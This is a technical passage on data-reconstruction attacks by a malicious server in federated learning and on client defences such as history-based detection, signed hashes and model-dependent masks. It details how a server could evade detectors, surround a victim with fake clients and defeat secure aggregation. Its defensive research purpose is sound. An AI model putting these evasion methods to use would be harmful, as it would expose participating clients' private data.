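| Attack | Without batch normalisation | Under FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| SEER | At most about 37% expected for large batches; untested | Fails after several ordinary steps; may survive a very low learning rate |
| Geminio | Works on vision transformers, which use layer normalisation | Works with a very low learning rate |
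| Canary gradient | Tested with layer normalisation | About 97% accurate or better at a learning rate of 0.001 |
| Honest models from different stages | Unaffected | Should work; untested |

Geminio was more effective on a vision transformer than on a ResNet34. For the canary, batch normalisation would make the photograph trivial to detect, because clients send the server averages that show whether the channel responded. Pasquini and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation to make their test harder.

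The canary also works with an ordinary learning rate. A rate of 0.001 is common, especially late in training, and a rate of 0.0005 reduced the loss of accuracy further. The server only has to check whether the two parameters have changed, so the sum of many steps works as well as a single gradient.

Wang and Li's broader claim, that an attack cannot be both highly effective and well hidden, is better supported. The canary is the hardest of these attacks to detect, but it reveals only one answer per question. Sending out honest models from different stages yields a noisy update. SEER usually recovers one image per batch, while the more conspicuous attack in *No More Guessing* could recover a whole batch. However, an attacker may want only one photograph or one answer.

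Clients can make the argument from FedAvg more reliable by refusing to train at an extremely low learning rate. An honest server would make almost no progress in a round at a rate of 0.000001, so clients would rarely lose anything useful by refusing. Rounding also limits how low the server can set the rate. At 0.000001, a standard 32-bit weight of 0.05 does not change in a step unless its gradient exceeds about 0.002, so smaller gradients never reach the server. Neither obstacle affects the canary at its ordinary rate of 0.001.

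## Comparing the received model with earlier rounds

In history-based detection, a client such as a hospital saves a model from an earlier round and uses it as a baseline for roughly what the next one should look like. The client can compare the two models' parameters to see how far they have moved. It can also run both models on its own data and compare their behaviour, usually their losses and gradients.

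Either comparison can expose a tampered model that looks normal on its own. A norm of 20 may be unremarkable for a layer, but it stands out if the same layer had a norm of 12 a week ago.

### How much honest models change between rounds

Honest training moves a model gradually. In FedSGD, a learning rate of 0.01 and an average gradient of norm 2 move the model by 0.02, less than 0.1% of the norm of a small network like the ResNet20 described earlier (about 27). FedAvg allows larger moves. A client that takes 240 such steps moves its copy by about 0.3 (1% of the norm) if the steps point in unrelated directions, and by 4.8 (18%) if they all point the same way.

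These distances grow with a higher learning rate and are larger early in training, when gradients are large. The other clients' data also affects them by pulling the shared model in directions that the client cannot predict. This is especially important in the method of Carletti and colleagues, where the client saves the model it trained itself, not the one it received. That model has just adapted to the client's own data, while the next honest model is an average over many clients. A hospital with an unusual scanner may therefore see its losses rise after every honest round.

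Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, used the same gradual change for the reverse problem, in which clients help an honest server spot poisoned updates. Each client calculates how the error rate for each class has changed since the previous model, and compares this with the changes between recent accepted models. With 20 earlier changes for comparison, a vote among ten clients caught every attack on a mature model and rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds on CIFAR-10. With only 10 earlier changes, the vote missed every attack in tests on a set of handwritten characters. When training started from scratch, the researchers waited 500 rounds before using the check, because error rates change sharply early in training even without an attack.

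A client that distrusts the server would have to save all these models itself, but it could then learn what change is normal for its own data instead of relying on fixed limits.

### Comparing parameters

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets of parameters. It should easily expose Geminio in its published form, because the server trains that model from a random start, not from the shared model. Two unrelated models, each with a norm of 27, are about 38 apart. That is far more than honest training would explain, even if every weight has an ordinary size. A careful server could start from the current shared model and keep its changes small, although this might weaken the attack.

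A client that checks only the total distance between rounds can miss small but harmful changes. In the canary-gradient attack, the server silences a channel for most clients by changing one scale from 1 to 0. This moves the model a distance of 1, within the honest range for FedAvg. But a client that compares parameters one by one would see a single scale drop to zero while its neighbours barely moved. Magnitude inspection cannot identify this zero as tampering, because honest models contain zeros too. The server could avoid the sudden drop by using a channel that has been dead for many rounds.

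Gomes, Mendes and Vilela (2025), in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, compared models neuron by neuron. They tested this against a different attack, in which the server retrains one or two neurons to respond to a particular person's record, so that the gradient reveals a sensitive attribute such as the person's gender. For each neuron, the client sorts the old and new weights into five intervals and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

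Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of old weights in an interval and q is the share of new ones. The client also calculates the divergence with p and q swapped, and uses the smaller result. Suppose the old shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the new ones are 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%. The smaller divergence is about 0.22, which exceeds the limit of 0.1556 that the researchers used in one test. If only 2% of the weights had moved to a neighbouring interval, it would be about 0.001.

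The check caught nearly every attack, but the attacks were fairly crude. In one example, a neuron's weights ranged from −0.25 to 0.15 before the attack and from −7.0 to 2.75 afterwards, a change that magnitude inspection would also detect. The check also ignores the order of the weights, so a server could rearrange a neuron's weights without changing the check's result. Measuring the distance between the old and new weights would reveal this. When a neuron looks suspicious, the client can replace its weights with the old ones and keep training, so a false alarm does little harm.

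### Comparing losses

Instead of examining the parameters, a client can check whether the new model still works on its data. Gomes and colleagues tested this on about 65,000 decisions by phone users to grant or deny apps' permission requests. The client raises an alarm if the model's error rate rises by more than chance would explain. About 8% of users had a false alarm, mostly a few users whose results fluctuated in early rounds.

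Clients with more data were slightly more likely to get a false alarm, because the test allows them less random variation. With an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 examples but only 0.4 for 10,000. A two-point rise without tampering would therefore set off an alarm with 10,000 examples but not with 100.

Accuracy counts only whether each answer is right. Carletti and colleagues compare the whole distribution of losses, in what they call Algorithm 2:

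1. The client runs the saved and received models on all its examples and records every loss.
2. For each model, it calculates the mean, the standard deviation, the largest loss and the 95th percentile (the value that only 5% of losses exceed). It also divides the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, which measures how uneven the losses are.
3. It applies four checks to the results.
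4. If the received model fails at least two checks, the client refuses to train.

Suppose a client has 100 photographs. Under the saved model, the losses have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The server then sends a Geminio model whose query matches one photograph. That photograph now has a loss of 20, and the other 99 have losses of 0.1. With the standard thresholds, the checks give:

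| Check | Fails if | Saved model | Received model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | above 10 and more than 10 times the old value | 1.6 | 20 | Fails |
| Share of losses above 1.4 (old mean plus three standard deviations) | above 10% | – | 1% | Passes |
| 95th percentile | more than 3 times the old value | 1.1 | 0.1 | Passes |
| Coefficient of variation | more than 1.5 times the old value | 0.6 | 6.6 | Fails |

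Two checks fail, so the client refuses to train. Geminio fails because it works by giving the matching photographs much larger losses than the rest. The server can do this without any unusually large parameter, since many ordinary changes can add up to a large loss.

The rule can miss simpler tampering. Suppose the server sends the same client a nearly untrained model with ten classes, as it might if it sent honest models from the wrong stage of training. Every photograph has a loss of about 2.3, the value for random guessing. All the losses exceed 1.4, so one check fails. The other three pass because the 95th percentile has only doubled, the largest loss is far below 10 and the losses are more even than before. The client would therefore train, even though the model's accuracy had fallen to about 10%, which a plain accuracy check would catch.

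### Comparing gradients

Algorithm 3 looks for gradients that have shrunk. The client calculates a separate gradient for each example under both models, takes the norm of each gradient, and compares the averages and standard deviations. With the standard thresholds, it refuses to train if at least two of these statements are true:

- The average norm has fallen by more than half.
- The standard deviation of the norms has fallen by more than a fifth.
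- The average norm is less than a tenth of its old value.

A fall to less than a tenth is also a fall of more than half, so it always sets off the alarm on its own.

Carletti and colleagues designed this test for SEER after finding that SEER models produce much smaller gradients than the honest models before them. They attribute this to the server training the model together with its secret decoder. This is probably because the training penalises whatever the decoder fails to remove from the unwanted images, and shrinking all the gradients reduces that remainder. If the gradient norms had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 under the saved model, and a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 under the received one, all three statements would be true.

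D-SNR does not detect this change because it compares examples only with one another. Norms of 2, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 0.67, and so do norms of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A client that has saved a model from an earlier round can see that all four norms have shrunk tenfold.

A model with small gradients can still be badly wrong if slight changes to its parameters barely affect its output. Wang and Li argued that a SEER model should start with high losses on the client's data. Carletti and colleagues plot an example in which the victim's accuracy collapsed when the server sent either a SEER or a Geminio model at round 150. SEER may therefore fail the loss test as well.

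### Results when every client takes part

Carletti and colleagues simulated federations of 10 clients over 200 rounds and of 100 clients over 100 rounds. They used five standard image datasets and gave each client a different mixture of classes. In the main tests, every client took part in every round, so the saved model was normally one round old. The server sent tampered models only to chosen victims, at four points between the second round and the end of training.

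The evaluation covered SEER, Geminio, Scale-MIA and the paired-weights attack in 22 settings, with ten runs of each. Algorithms 2 and 3, combined with the structure checks in Algorithm 1, had a true positive rate of 1.000 in every setting. The structure checks alone should catch Scale-MIA and paired weights at the standard thresholds, so only the SEER and Geminio results test comparison with earlier rounds.

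The false positive rates varied more:

| Setting | False positive rate, standard thresholds |
|---|---|
| 10 clients, CIFAR-10, Scale-MIA | 0.339 |
| 10 clients, Fashion-MNIST, Scale-MIA | 0.243 |
| 10 clients, CIFAR-10, SEER | 0.073 |
| The other 8 settings with 10 clients | 0.001 or less |
| All 11 settings with 100 clients | 0.009 or less |

Most of the false alarms in the two worst settings came from the loss test, possibly because a client's saved model fits its own data very closely. If the mean and standard deviation of the saved losses are both 0.05, any new loss above 0.2 counts as a spike. An honest average of ten clients' models could easily push a tenth of the losses above 0.2 and triple the 95th percentile, which would set off the alarm.

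The researchers used the training set-up from each attack's original paper, which may explain why the same network and dataset produced a rate of 0.339 in the Scale-MIA runs but 0.073 in the SEER runs. They also ran a smaller test, with three runs per setting, in which clients had similar data. The false positive rate for Geminio on Tiny ImageNet with 10 clients rose from 0.000 to 0.228 in this test, even though similar data should make honest models easier to recognise. A federation would need to measure the rate with its own data and training settings before relying on the detector.

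More conservative thresholds, such as requiring the largest loss to exceed 25 instead of 10, reduced the two highest rates to 0.041 and 0.037. The true positive rate stayed close to 1, but the detailed results for this change cover Scale-MIA, which the structure checks can catch regardless of the loss thresholds. Carletti and colleagues report that other settings behaved similarly.

### How many alarms are real

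The hospital described earlier takes part in 200 rounds and receives a tampered model in one of them. Its false alarms come from the other 199 rounds, so if the detector catches the attack, the share of alarms that are real is about

1 ÷ (1 + 199 × false positive rate)

| False positive rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.339 | 67.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.041 | 8.2 | 11% |
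| 0.009 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 83% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.041, the hospital can reasonably skip every suspicious round, because it loses only about eight honest ones. But it should not accuse the server because of one alarm, since eight out of nine alarms are false. At a rate of 0.339, the hospital would lose a third of its training by skipping suspicious rounds.

An alarm is more likely to be real when the attack takes several rounds. If the server tampers with 12 of the 200 rounds, as in the slower attacks on a whole batch, and the detector catches all 12, about 61% of alarms are real at a false-positive rate of 0.041.

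Repeated alarms are weaker evidence of tampering than they seem, because false alarms are not independent. Gomes and colleagues found that the same few clients may get most of them. A client that skips a round after a false alarm may also get another, because it has no newly trained model to save and its next comparison covers two rounds of honest change instead of one.

### Computing cost

Carletti and colleagues timed the tests on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, for a client with 64 small images:

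| Test | ResNet18 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 (losses) | 1.4 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Algorithm 3 (gradients) | 10.5 seconds | 18.9 seconds |

The running time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so a hospital with 6,400 images might need about 17 minutes per round to run Algorithm 3 on a ResNet18. A phone would take much longer per image.

Testing a random sample would save time, and it should work against SEER if the model shrinks the gradients of nearly all examples. It is riskier against Geminio. If one image in 6,400 matches the server's query, a sample of 640 has a 10% chance of including it, and the other images may show nothing wrong. To be sure of including it, the client would need to calculate the loss for every image it was about to train on.

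### Attacks adapted to the detector

The perfect detection rate applies to attacks whose designers did not know about these tests. Garov and colleagues designed SEER to evade checks on a single model's gradients, not checks that compare the model with an earlier one.

Shan and colleagues had already noted that clients could detect Geminio by inspecting the loss of each example, and that a server could respond by suppressing those losses while training the model. In the example with 100 photographs, the server could reduce the matching photograph's loss from 20 to 9. The largest loss would then be below the limit of 10, so only the coefficient of variation would fail its check, and Algorithm 2 would raise no alarm.

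This should hardly weaken the attack. At a loss of 9, the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.0001, so the signal backpropagated from the output layer for the photograph is already within about 0.01% of its maximum. Algorithm 3 might still detect the model, because if the other 99 gradients are close to zero, the average norm falls below a tenth of its old value unless the matching photograph's norm is at least ten times the old average.

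A server using SEER could try to restore the size of the gradients by shrinking the weights before normalisation layers. If SEER's gradients are ten times too small, dividing those weights by ten would give Algorithm 3 gradients of normal size. The server could then divide the returned gradients by ten before giving them to its decoder. But a client that also compared parameters would notice that the weights had shrunk tenfold, and Algorithm 2 might still detect the poor performance.

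The server could also spread its changes over several rounds, keeping each change within the limits. Local training makes this harder because the client saves the model after adjusting it to its own data. But if the server sets a very low learning rate, the saved model stays close to the one the server sent, so the baseline shifts along with the server's changes.

The server cannot measure the losses on data it has never seen, which is its main difficulty. Andreina and colleagues tested malicious clients with the same difficulty, who adjusted their poisoned updates until the updates passed the check on the attackers' own data. The vote among honest clients still caught every adapted attack in two of three settings and missed 11% in the third. But those clients voted in groups of ten and received the earlier models from an honest server. A single client facing a malicious server has neither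 advantage, and the server may have data similar to the client's.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Algorithms 2 and 3 against an attack designed to evade them. The algorithms also need testing against newer attacks. *ARES* (2026), which appeared after Carletti and colleagues had finished their experiments, describes an attack that recovers data from large batches without changing the model's architecture.

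## Why comparison fails when the server chooses the clients

A client can compare models across rounds only if it holds a recent, honest model from earlier. In a federation of phones, the server largely decides whether it does. The argument has four steps:

1. Comparison needs a baseline that is recent and that the server has not tampered with.
2. A client receives the shared model, and so gets a baseline, only when it takes part in a round.
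3. The server chooses which clients take part in each round.
4. The server therefore decides whether a client has a baseline, how old it is and whether it is honest.

A phone may, however, hold a model that it did not get by taking part in training. Google's keyboard runs its released models on the phone, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), so every phone with the keyboard has one. But that model predates the current training run, so it is an old baseline at best.

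The server also can't force a phone to take part, because phones join only while they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a server's control over sampling as limited for this reason. But a server can always pass over an available phone, which is enough to leave that phone without a baseline.

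The phone would not know that this had happened. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that a client can't verify that the server followed the agreed selection method, because it has no reliable view of the other clients. Some honest methods also favour certain clients. Oort, for example, scores each client by its training losses and speed, so a slow phone with low losses might rarely be selected.

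The argument is much weaker for hospitals, because a hospital in a federation of ten expects to take part in every round and would notice if the invitations stopped.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* argues that clients in standard federated learning have no foolproof way to distinguish tampering from legitimate training, partly because each client gets "only intermittent views of the shared model". Clients also don't know what data the others hold, and training involves randomness they can't reproduce.

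### How often a phone takes part

Suppose an honest server picks 1 client in 1,000 at random for each round. The chance that it has not picked a particular client before round t is 0.999^(t−1):

| Round | Clients with no earlier model | Clients with a model from the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1% |

By round 3,000 nearly every client has some earlier model, but hardly any client has a fresh one.

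A malicious server targeting a particular client in round 1,000 can raise the chance that the client is a newcomer from 37% to 100% by leaving it out of all earlier rounds. If the attack can target any client, the server doesn't need to interfere with the sampling. In a population of one million, about 370 of the 1,000 clients in round 1,000 are newcomers, and the server only has to identify them.

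Papers on algorithm design assume this situation. *Federated Reconstruction* (2021) assumes that a client almost never has anything saved from an earlier round, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that anything a returning client saved is likely to be stale.

Google's figures for its Gboard keyboard show how this works in practice. Xu and colleagues trained each model with at least 6,500 phones per round. They set the timer that spaces out a phone's contributions to between 48 and 144 hours. These are four of their models for predicting the next word:

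| Language | Rounds | Estimated phones | Timer | Shortest gap between one phone's rounds | Most rounds for one phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 54 | 8 |
| German | 930 | 3.24 million | 48 hours | 212 | 4 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 4.21 million | 144 hours | 526 | 3 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,600 | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 909 | 3 |

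The last two columns are extremes, so a typical phone waited longer and took part less often. These limits also rule out methods that need a long record. The vote by Andreina and colleagues, for example, relied on 20 earlier changes, but no phone in any of Xu and colleagues' models took part more than eight times.

Daly and colleagues measured how many phones took part in training a Japanese language model, which Google trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days on its older system. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a training task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished, usually because someone unplugged the phone or it lost its connection.

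With 6,500 phones per round, the 3,000 rounds allowed 19.5 million contributions, or 0.55 per available phone. If the server had picked phones at random, about 58% would have contributed nothing. The actual figure was 76%, because phones that are available more often, or at unpopular times, are more likely to be picked. A phone that its owner rarely charges is therefore especially likely to have no baseline, even when the server is honest.

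Google spaced out each phone's rounds because it trained these models with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the finished model depends very little on any one person's data. The privacy guarantee is stronger when each phone takes part rarely and with long gaps. For the Spanish model, Xu and colleagues lengthened the timer from 24 to 144 hours and the shortest gap rose from 313 rounds to 526, which helped to cut the measured privacy loss by more than half. Selecting phones more often would give them fresher baselines but weaken this guarantee. The guarantee depends on the server following the protocol, so it doesn't protect phones from tampered models.

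### The tests with partial participation

Carletti and colleagues tested whether their detector still works when clients miss rounds. They repeated their experiments with SEER and Geminio on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, but let only 30% of clients take part in each round. They report the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the thresholds change. An area of 1 means the detector separates attacks from honest rounds perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

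| Attack | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| SEER | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Geminio | 0.991 | 0.999 |

These very good results show that the comparison still works when a few rounds are missing. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest rounds would have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.989.

But the clients missed only a few rounds at a time. At 30% participation, the average gap between a client's rounds is 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 rounds, and about 97% of clients have a model from the last ten rounds. The shortest gaps in the Gboard models were 16 to 270 times longer than this average. Carletti and colleagues call their 100-client setting "cross-device", but its sampling is much closer to that of a hospital federation whose members sometimes skip a round.

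The researchers made sure that the victims took part in the attack rounds, as a malicious server would, but the server did not otherwise choose clients to deprive the victims of a baseline, give them a bad one or let an existing one go stale.

### A client with no earlier model

A client may have no earlier model to compare with because the server has never selected it before. For this case, Carletti and colleagues use a randomly initialised model as the baseline and suggest a public pre-trained model as an alternative. They argue that neither would show the abnormal losses and gradients of a tampered model, so the difference should expose the attack.

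The tests barely cover clients that are attacked the first time they participate. They include attacks in round 2 and then none until round 40 or later. At 30% participation, 70% of victims in round 2 are newcomers, but by round 40 the chance that a victim is a newcomer is less than one in a million. Detection is also easy for a newcomer in round 2, because the honest model has had only one round of training and still resembles a random one. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about a client that first joins in round 1,000.

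For such a client, the honest model is also very different from the baseline. An untrained classifier gives every class about the same probability, so its loss on each example is close to ln(number of classes). That is 2.3 for 10 classes and 5.3 for 200. Suppose a client has 100 photographs from 200 classes, and its random baseline gives losses with a mean of 5.3, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a maximum of 5.8. With the standard thresholds, the four checks on losses would treat three possible models like this:

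| Check | Fails if | Honest trained model | Geminio model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | above 58 | 7.8, passes | 20, passes | 5.8, passes |
| Share of losses above 5.9 | above 10% | 2%, passes | 1%, passes | 0%, passes |
| 95th percentile | above 17 | 4.5, passes | 0.1, passes | 5.6, passes |
| Coefficient of variation | above 0.06 | 1.0, fails | 6.6, fails | 0.04, passes |

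In the previous section, a client with a recent baseline caught the Geminio model because it failed two checks. With a random baseline, the limit for the largest loss rises to 58, so the same model fails only one check and the client trains on it. The honest model also fails that check, because almost any trained model has more uneven losses than a random one.

The comparison has become an absolute test of quality. It raises an alarm mainly when the received model does clearly worse than random guessing on more than a tenth of the client's examples. A SEER model might fail this test if its losses are high enough, but an untampered model might also fail if it makes many confident mistakes on an unusual client's data.

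If a new client uses a random model as its baseline, an untrained model passes every check because the client is comparing it with the same kind of model. In one version of gradient suppression, the server sends a poorly trained model to the victim and a well-trained one to everyone else. A victim that had just joined and used a random baseline would find nothing wrong.

The gradient test has the opposite problem of raising false alarms. A sharp drop in gradients triggers it, but successful training also causes such a drop. If the random baseline gives an average gradient norm of 4 and an honest, well-trained model gives 0.3, the average has fallen below a tenth of the baseline and the client refuses to train. A newcomer could do better by checking losses and gradients together, because small gradients are normal when losses are low but suspicious at any stage of training when losses are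 high.

A pre-trained model is a better baseline if the federation started from it and the client can get it from someone other than the server. The client can then compare every parameter exactly in the first round, but in later rounds the baseline is out of date.

A cautious newcomer could also save the first model it receives and withdraw without training, which would give it a baseline for next time without revealing anything. In the Japanese training run, each of the 8.5 million contributing phones took part 2.3 times on average, so if every phone had skipped its first time, the run would have lost about 44% of all contributions. The saved model might also be hundreds of rounds old by the next invitation, or the server might have tampered with it.

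### A client with an old baseline

The longer a client has been away, the more change it has to accept as normal. Suppose the shared model has a norm of 27 and moves by 0.3 in each round, in unrelated directions. After three rounds it is about 0.5 from where it started, and after 561 rounds about 7. (In one English Gboard model described by Daly and colleagues, 561 rounds was the shortest gap for any phone after 5,000 rounds.) If the moves mostly point the same way, the distance is much larger.

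A client that returns after 561 rounds must therefore allow a distance of at least 7. It could still detect a model the server had trained from a new random start, which would be about 38 away. It would not notice if the server moved the current shared model by 2 or 3, although a client that had been away for only three rounds might.

An old baseline also makes the loss checks more lenient. If the saved model was 40% accurate and the current honest model is 80% accurate, a tampered model with 50% accuracy looks like an improvement.

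A server that controls when each phone is selected can exploit this. Suppose it selects a phone in round 50, when the shared model is still poor, and keeps a copy of that model. It doesn't select the phone again until round 1,000, when it sends the phone the old model and everyone else the current one, so that the phone's gradient dominates the sum.

The received model is almost identical to the one the phone saved, so comparing them shows almost no change. The phone could use its own clock to detect that the model has not improved in several weeks. But the operator might have paused or restarted training, and the phone can't check whether that happened.

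The gradient test could produce false alarms when a client goes a long time between rounds, for the same reason as with a random baseline. A client that last took part early in training may see a large drop in its gradients and reject an untampered model.

### A client with a tampered baseline

If a client does not recognise a tampered model, it trains the model and saves the result as the baseline for the next round. If the server then sends a similar tampered model, the client detects little change and trains again. The best time for the server to start is the client's first round, when the client has no earlier model to compare against.

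The client may also not notice when the server returns to honest training. Suppose the client saved the Geminio model above, and the next model is honest, with a mean loss of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95th percentile has risen from 0.1 to 1.1, so that check fails, but one failed check does not raise an alarm. The other three pass because the largest loss has fallen from 20 to 1.6, no loss counts as a spike, and the losses are more even than before.

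The gradient test flags only gradients that have shrunk. When an honest model follows a SEER model, the gradients grow, so the honest model passes the test. A client could check for sudden changes in both directions, since a sudden return to normal might reveal a past attack. By then the server already has the data, but the client could leave the federation and warn others.

Carletti and colleagues call the saved model "trusted". This was reasonable in their main experiments, where the detector caught every attack, so the client would have refused to train on each tampered model. It is much less reasonable after one missed attack, because the saved model may then be a tampered one. Keeping several old models would make it harder for the server to corrupt them all, but a client that takes part three times has at most two earlier models to compare with the third.

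### A server that is only occasionally malicious

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* assumes an "occasionally malicious" server, which attacks in a few rounds and trains honestly in the rest. The operator still gets a useful model, and most clients never receive anything suspicious. In attack rounds, the server only sets the model's parameters, chooses the participants and registers new clients. The protocol already allows all of this, so the messages themselves don't look wrong.

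The paper suggests that a few colluding employees could run an attack like this for a handful of rounds. It cites research showing that two or three employees can usually approve a change to a company's code.

A server that chooses the clients can wait to attack until a round when the victim has no baseline or a useless one. It can also attack a client the first time it selects it and never select it again, which leaves the client with only one model and nothing to compare it with. A client that runs the gradient test in only one round out of ten to save computing time would also miss a single attack nine times out of ten.

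Pasquini and colleagues note that gradient suppression recovers one client's update at a time, so a server needs n rounds to attack all n clients. The server can mix these attack rounds freely with honest ones. If ten hospitals train a model for 200 rounds, attacking each hospital once takes only 10 rounds, or 5% of the total.

The server has less freedom if its attack needs the same victim many times. The attack in *No More Guessing* took about 12 rounds to recover and verify a whole batch. With Gboard's 144-hour timer, the 11 gaps between those rounds would take at least 66 days, but the Japanese training run lasted only 38 days. The repeated rounds would also give the phone earlier models to compare with new ones, although all of them would be tampered models unless the server mixed in untampered ones.

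### Surrounding a client with fake ones

A server that controls sampling can also select a victim alongside the fake clients described earlier, known as sybils. To defeat secure aggregation, the sybils can return any values the server knows, not just zeros, because the server can subtract those values from the total.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points* measured how much protection each additional honest client provides. The researchers simulated rounds of 50 clients with 20 small photographs each, used the trap weights described earlier, and replaced some of the clients with fakes:

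| Honest clients, including the victim | Share of the victim's photographs that the server could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.250 |
| 30 | 0.133 |
| 40 | 0 |

For a victim surrounded only by fake clients, the paper's text gives 95%, but its table gives 0.867. With 10 honest clients, each neuron's gradient can mix up to 200 photographs instead of 20, so fewer neurons respond to only one of the victim's photographs. With 40 honest clients, it can mix up to 800, and the server could not isolate any of the victim's photographs.

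If the server sampled clients honestly, a small share of fake clients would be nearly harmless. With 1,000 fakes among 100,000 registered clients, random rounds of 50 would include about one fake every two rounds, and almost always 48 or 49 of the victim's 49 fellow participants would be honest. A server that chooses the participants can fill all 49 of those places with fakes. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about rounds of a few hundred clients, where the server can create a dishonest majority even if 99% of the population is honest.

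Very large rounds make this harder, because the server needs 6,499 fake clients to surround one phone in a round of 6,500. The 189 artificial devices that Google researchers once added to Gboard would be enough only for a round of 190.

A malicious server can sometimes read a victim's update without controlling all the other clients. In the masking protocol, the remaining clients help the server remove one of two masks from each update, depending on whether the client that sent it dropped out. The server can tell some clients that the victim dropped out and tell the rest that it did not. Suppose a round has 100 clients and any 67 of them can help remove a mask. If the server controls 34 clients, it can split the other 66 into two groups of 33. Each group plus the 34 controlled clients makes 67, so the server can remove both masks and read the victim's update. In general, Jiang and colleagues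 show that the server needs to control at least 2t − s clients, where s is the number of clients in the round and t is the number needed to remove a mask.

Distributed differential privacy protects the victim less than it expects, because each client adds only a small share of the noise and relies on the others to add the rest. In a round of 100 clients, each client's noise has about a tenth of the intended standard deviation. If the other 99 are fakes that add no noise, the victim's update is protected only by its own share. Gradient suppression doesn't give the attacker this advantage, because the silenced honest clients still add their shares.

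The server can reduce the remaining noise by averaging. In one test of trap weights, up to 70 of 1,000 neurons isolated the same photograph, which gives the server up to 70 noisy copies. If the noise in each copy is independent, averaging 70 copies reduces the noise by a factor of about eight.

A minority of dishonest clients also weakens the guarantee. Jiang and colleagues simulated 50 training rounds, each with 70 of 700 clients. The privacy budget, ε, was 6, so except with a small probability, one client's data could change the odds of any result by a factor of at most e⁶, or about 400. When 40% of the participants added no noise, the actual ε rose to 11.8 and the factor to about 130,000.

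Fake clients are especially damaging to history-based detection because the server does not have to tamper with the model. It can send the victim the genuine shared model, isolate the victim's update and reconstruct the data as a passive server would. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes such a server, which follows the training protocol honestly and manipulates only client selection. Even a client with a perfect copy of last round's model would find nothing wrong, because the model it receives is genuine. The client would need some assurance about the other participants, for example from a trusted registry of clients' keys or a selection method that the server does not control.

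## Checks that involve other clients or outside parties

A client working alone cannot see what the server sent to others, what the model looked like in rounds it missed, or who else is taking part. Other clients and outside parties can supply some of this information.

### Comparing signed hashes

Clients can counter model inconsistency most directly by comparing the models they received. Each client can send the others a hash of its model rather than the whole model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one parameter changes. If any two hashes differ, the clients stop.

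These messages pass through the server, which could replace the hashes so that they all match. Pasquini and colleagues therefore propose that each client sign its hash with a private key, so that the others can verify it with that client's public key. The clients must already know one another's genuine public keys, which requires a public-key infrastructure (PKI), a trusted registry that links each key to a client.

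Comparing hashes between clients exposes attacks that inspection misses. In the canary-gradient attack, most clients receive a model with only two altered parameters, which still changes the hash. The comparison also catches a server that sends the victim an honest model from early in training and everyone else a later one, even though every parameter came from honest training.

The comparison requires one extra communication round, during which phones have to stay online. Clients can sometimes combine this round with the key exchange that sets up secure aggregation. Protocols that reuse old keys skip that exchange in many rounds, so the comparison still needs its own communication round in those cases.

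Some protocols make the comparison depend on fewer parties. In *Armadillo* (2025), clients send their hashes to a group of helpers, who take a majority vote and exclude any client whose hash differs. Under gradient suppression, only the victim's hash would differ, so the helpers would exclude its update and the server would get a sum of zeros. In *Setup Once, Secure Always*, several intermediate servers pass on the authentication codes that clients compare. The clients have to trust that at least one of these servers is honest, because if all of them colluded with the main server, they could pass one code to the victim and another to everyone else.

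### Masks that depend on the model

Secure aggregation can enforce consistency without a separate comparison. Suppose two clients hold 5 and 3 and share a mask of 7. The first sends 5 + 7 = 12, the second sends 3 − 7 = −4, and the server adds these to get 8.

Pasquini and colleagues propose that clients compute each mask from both their shared secret and the parameters they received. If both clients received the same model, they compute the same mask and the server still gets 8. If the second client received a different model, it computes a different mask, say 2, and sends 3 − 2 = 1. The server now gets 13 and can't learn anything useful from it because it doesn't know either mask.

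Including the model's hash in the seed that generates each mask adds no communication round. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) do this in *Flamingo*, a secure aggregation protocol for many rounds of training, and report that it adds no overhead. No client has to notice an attack or decide whether to withdraw. But one corrupted download can spoil an honest round for everyone, and the spoiled sum does not show which client received it.

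Both methods require every client to receive exactly the same model. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that this excludes personalised federated learning, where clients receive different models by design. It also excludes asynchronous training, where clients start from different versions of the model.

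### The same tampered model for everyone

Consistency is not honesty. If the server sends the same tampered model to every client, all the hashes match and all the masks cancel. Many of the attacks described earlier work this way:

| Attack | Can the server send everyone the same model? |
|---|---|
| Gradient suppression | No |
| Honest models from different stages | No |
| Canary gradient | Yes, but it no longer learns who has the photograph |
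| Gradient magnification | Yes |
| Imprint layers, paired weights and trap weights | Yes |
| SEER and Geminio | Yes |
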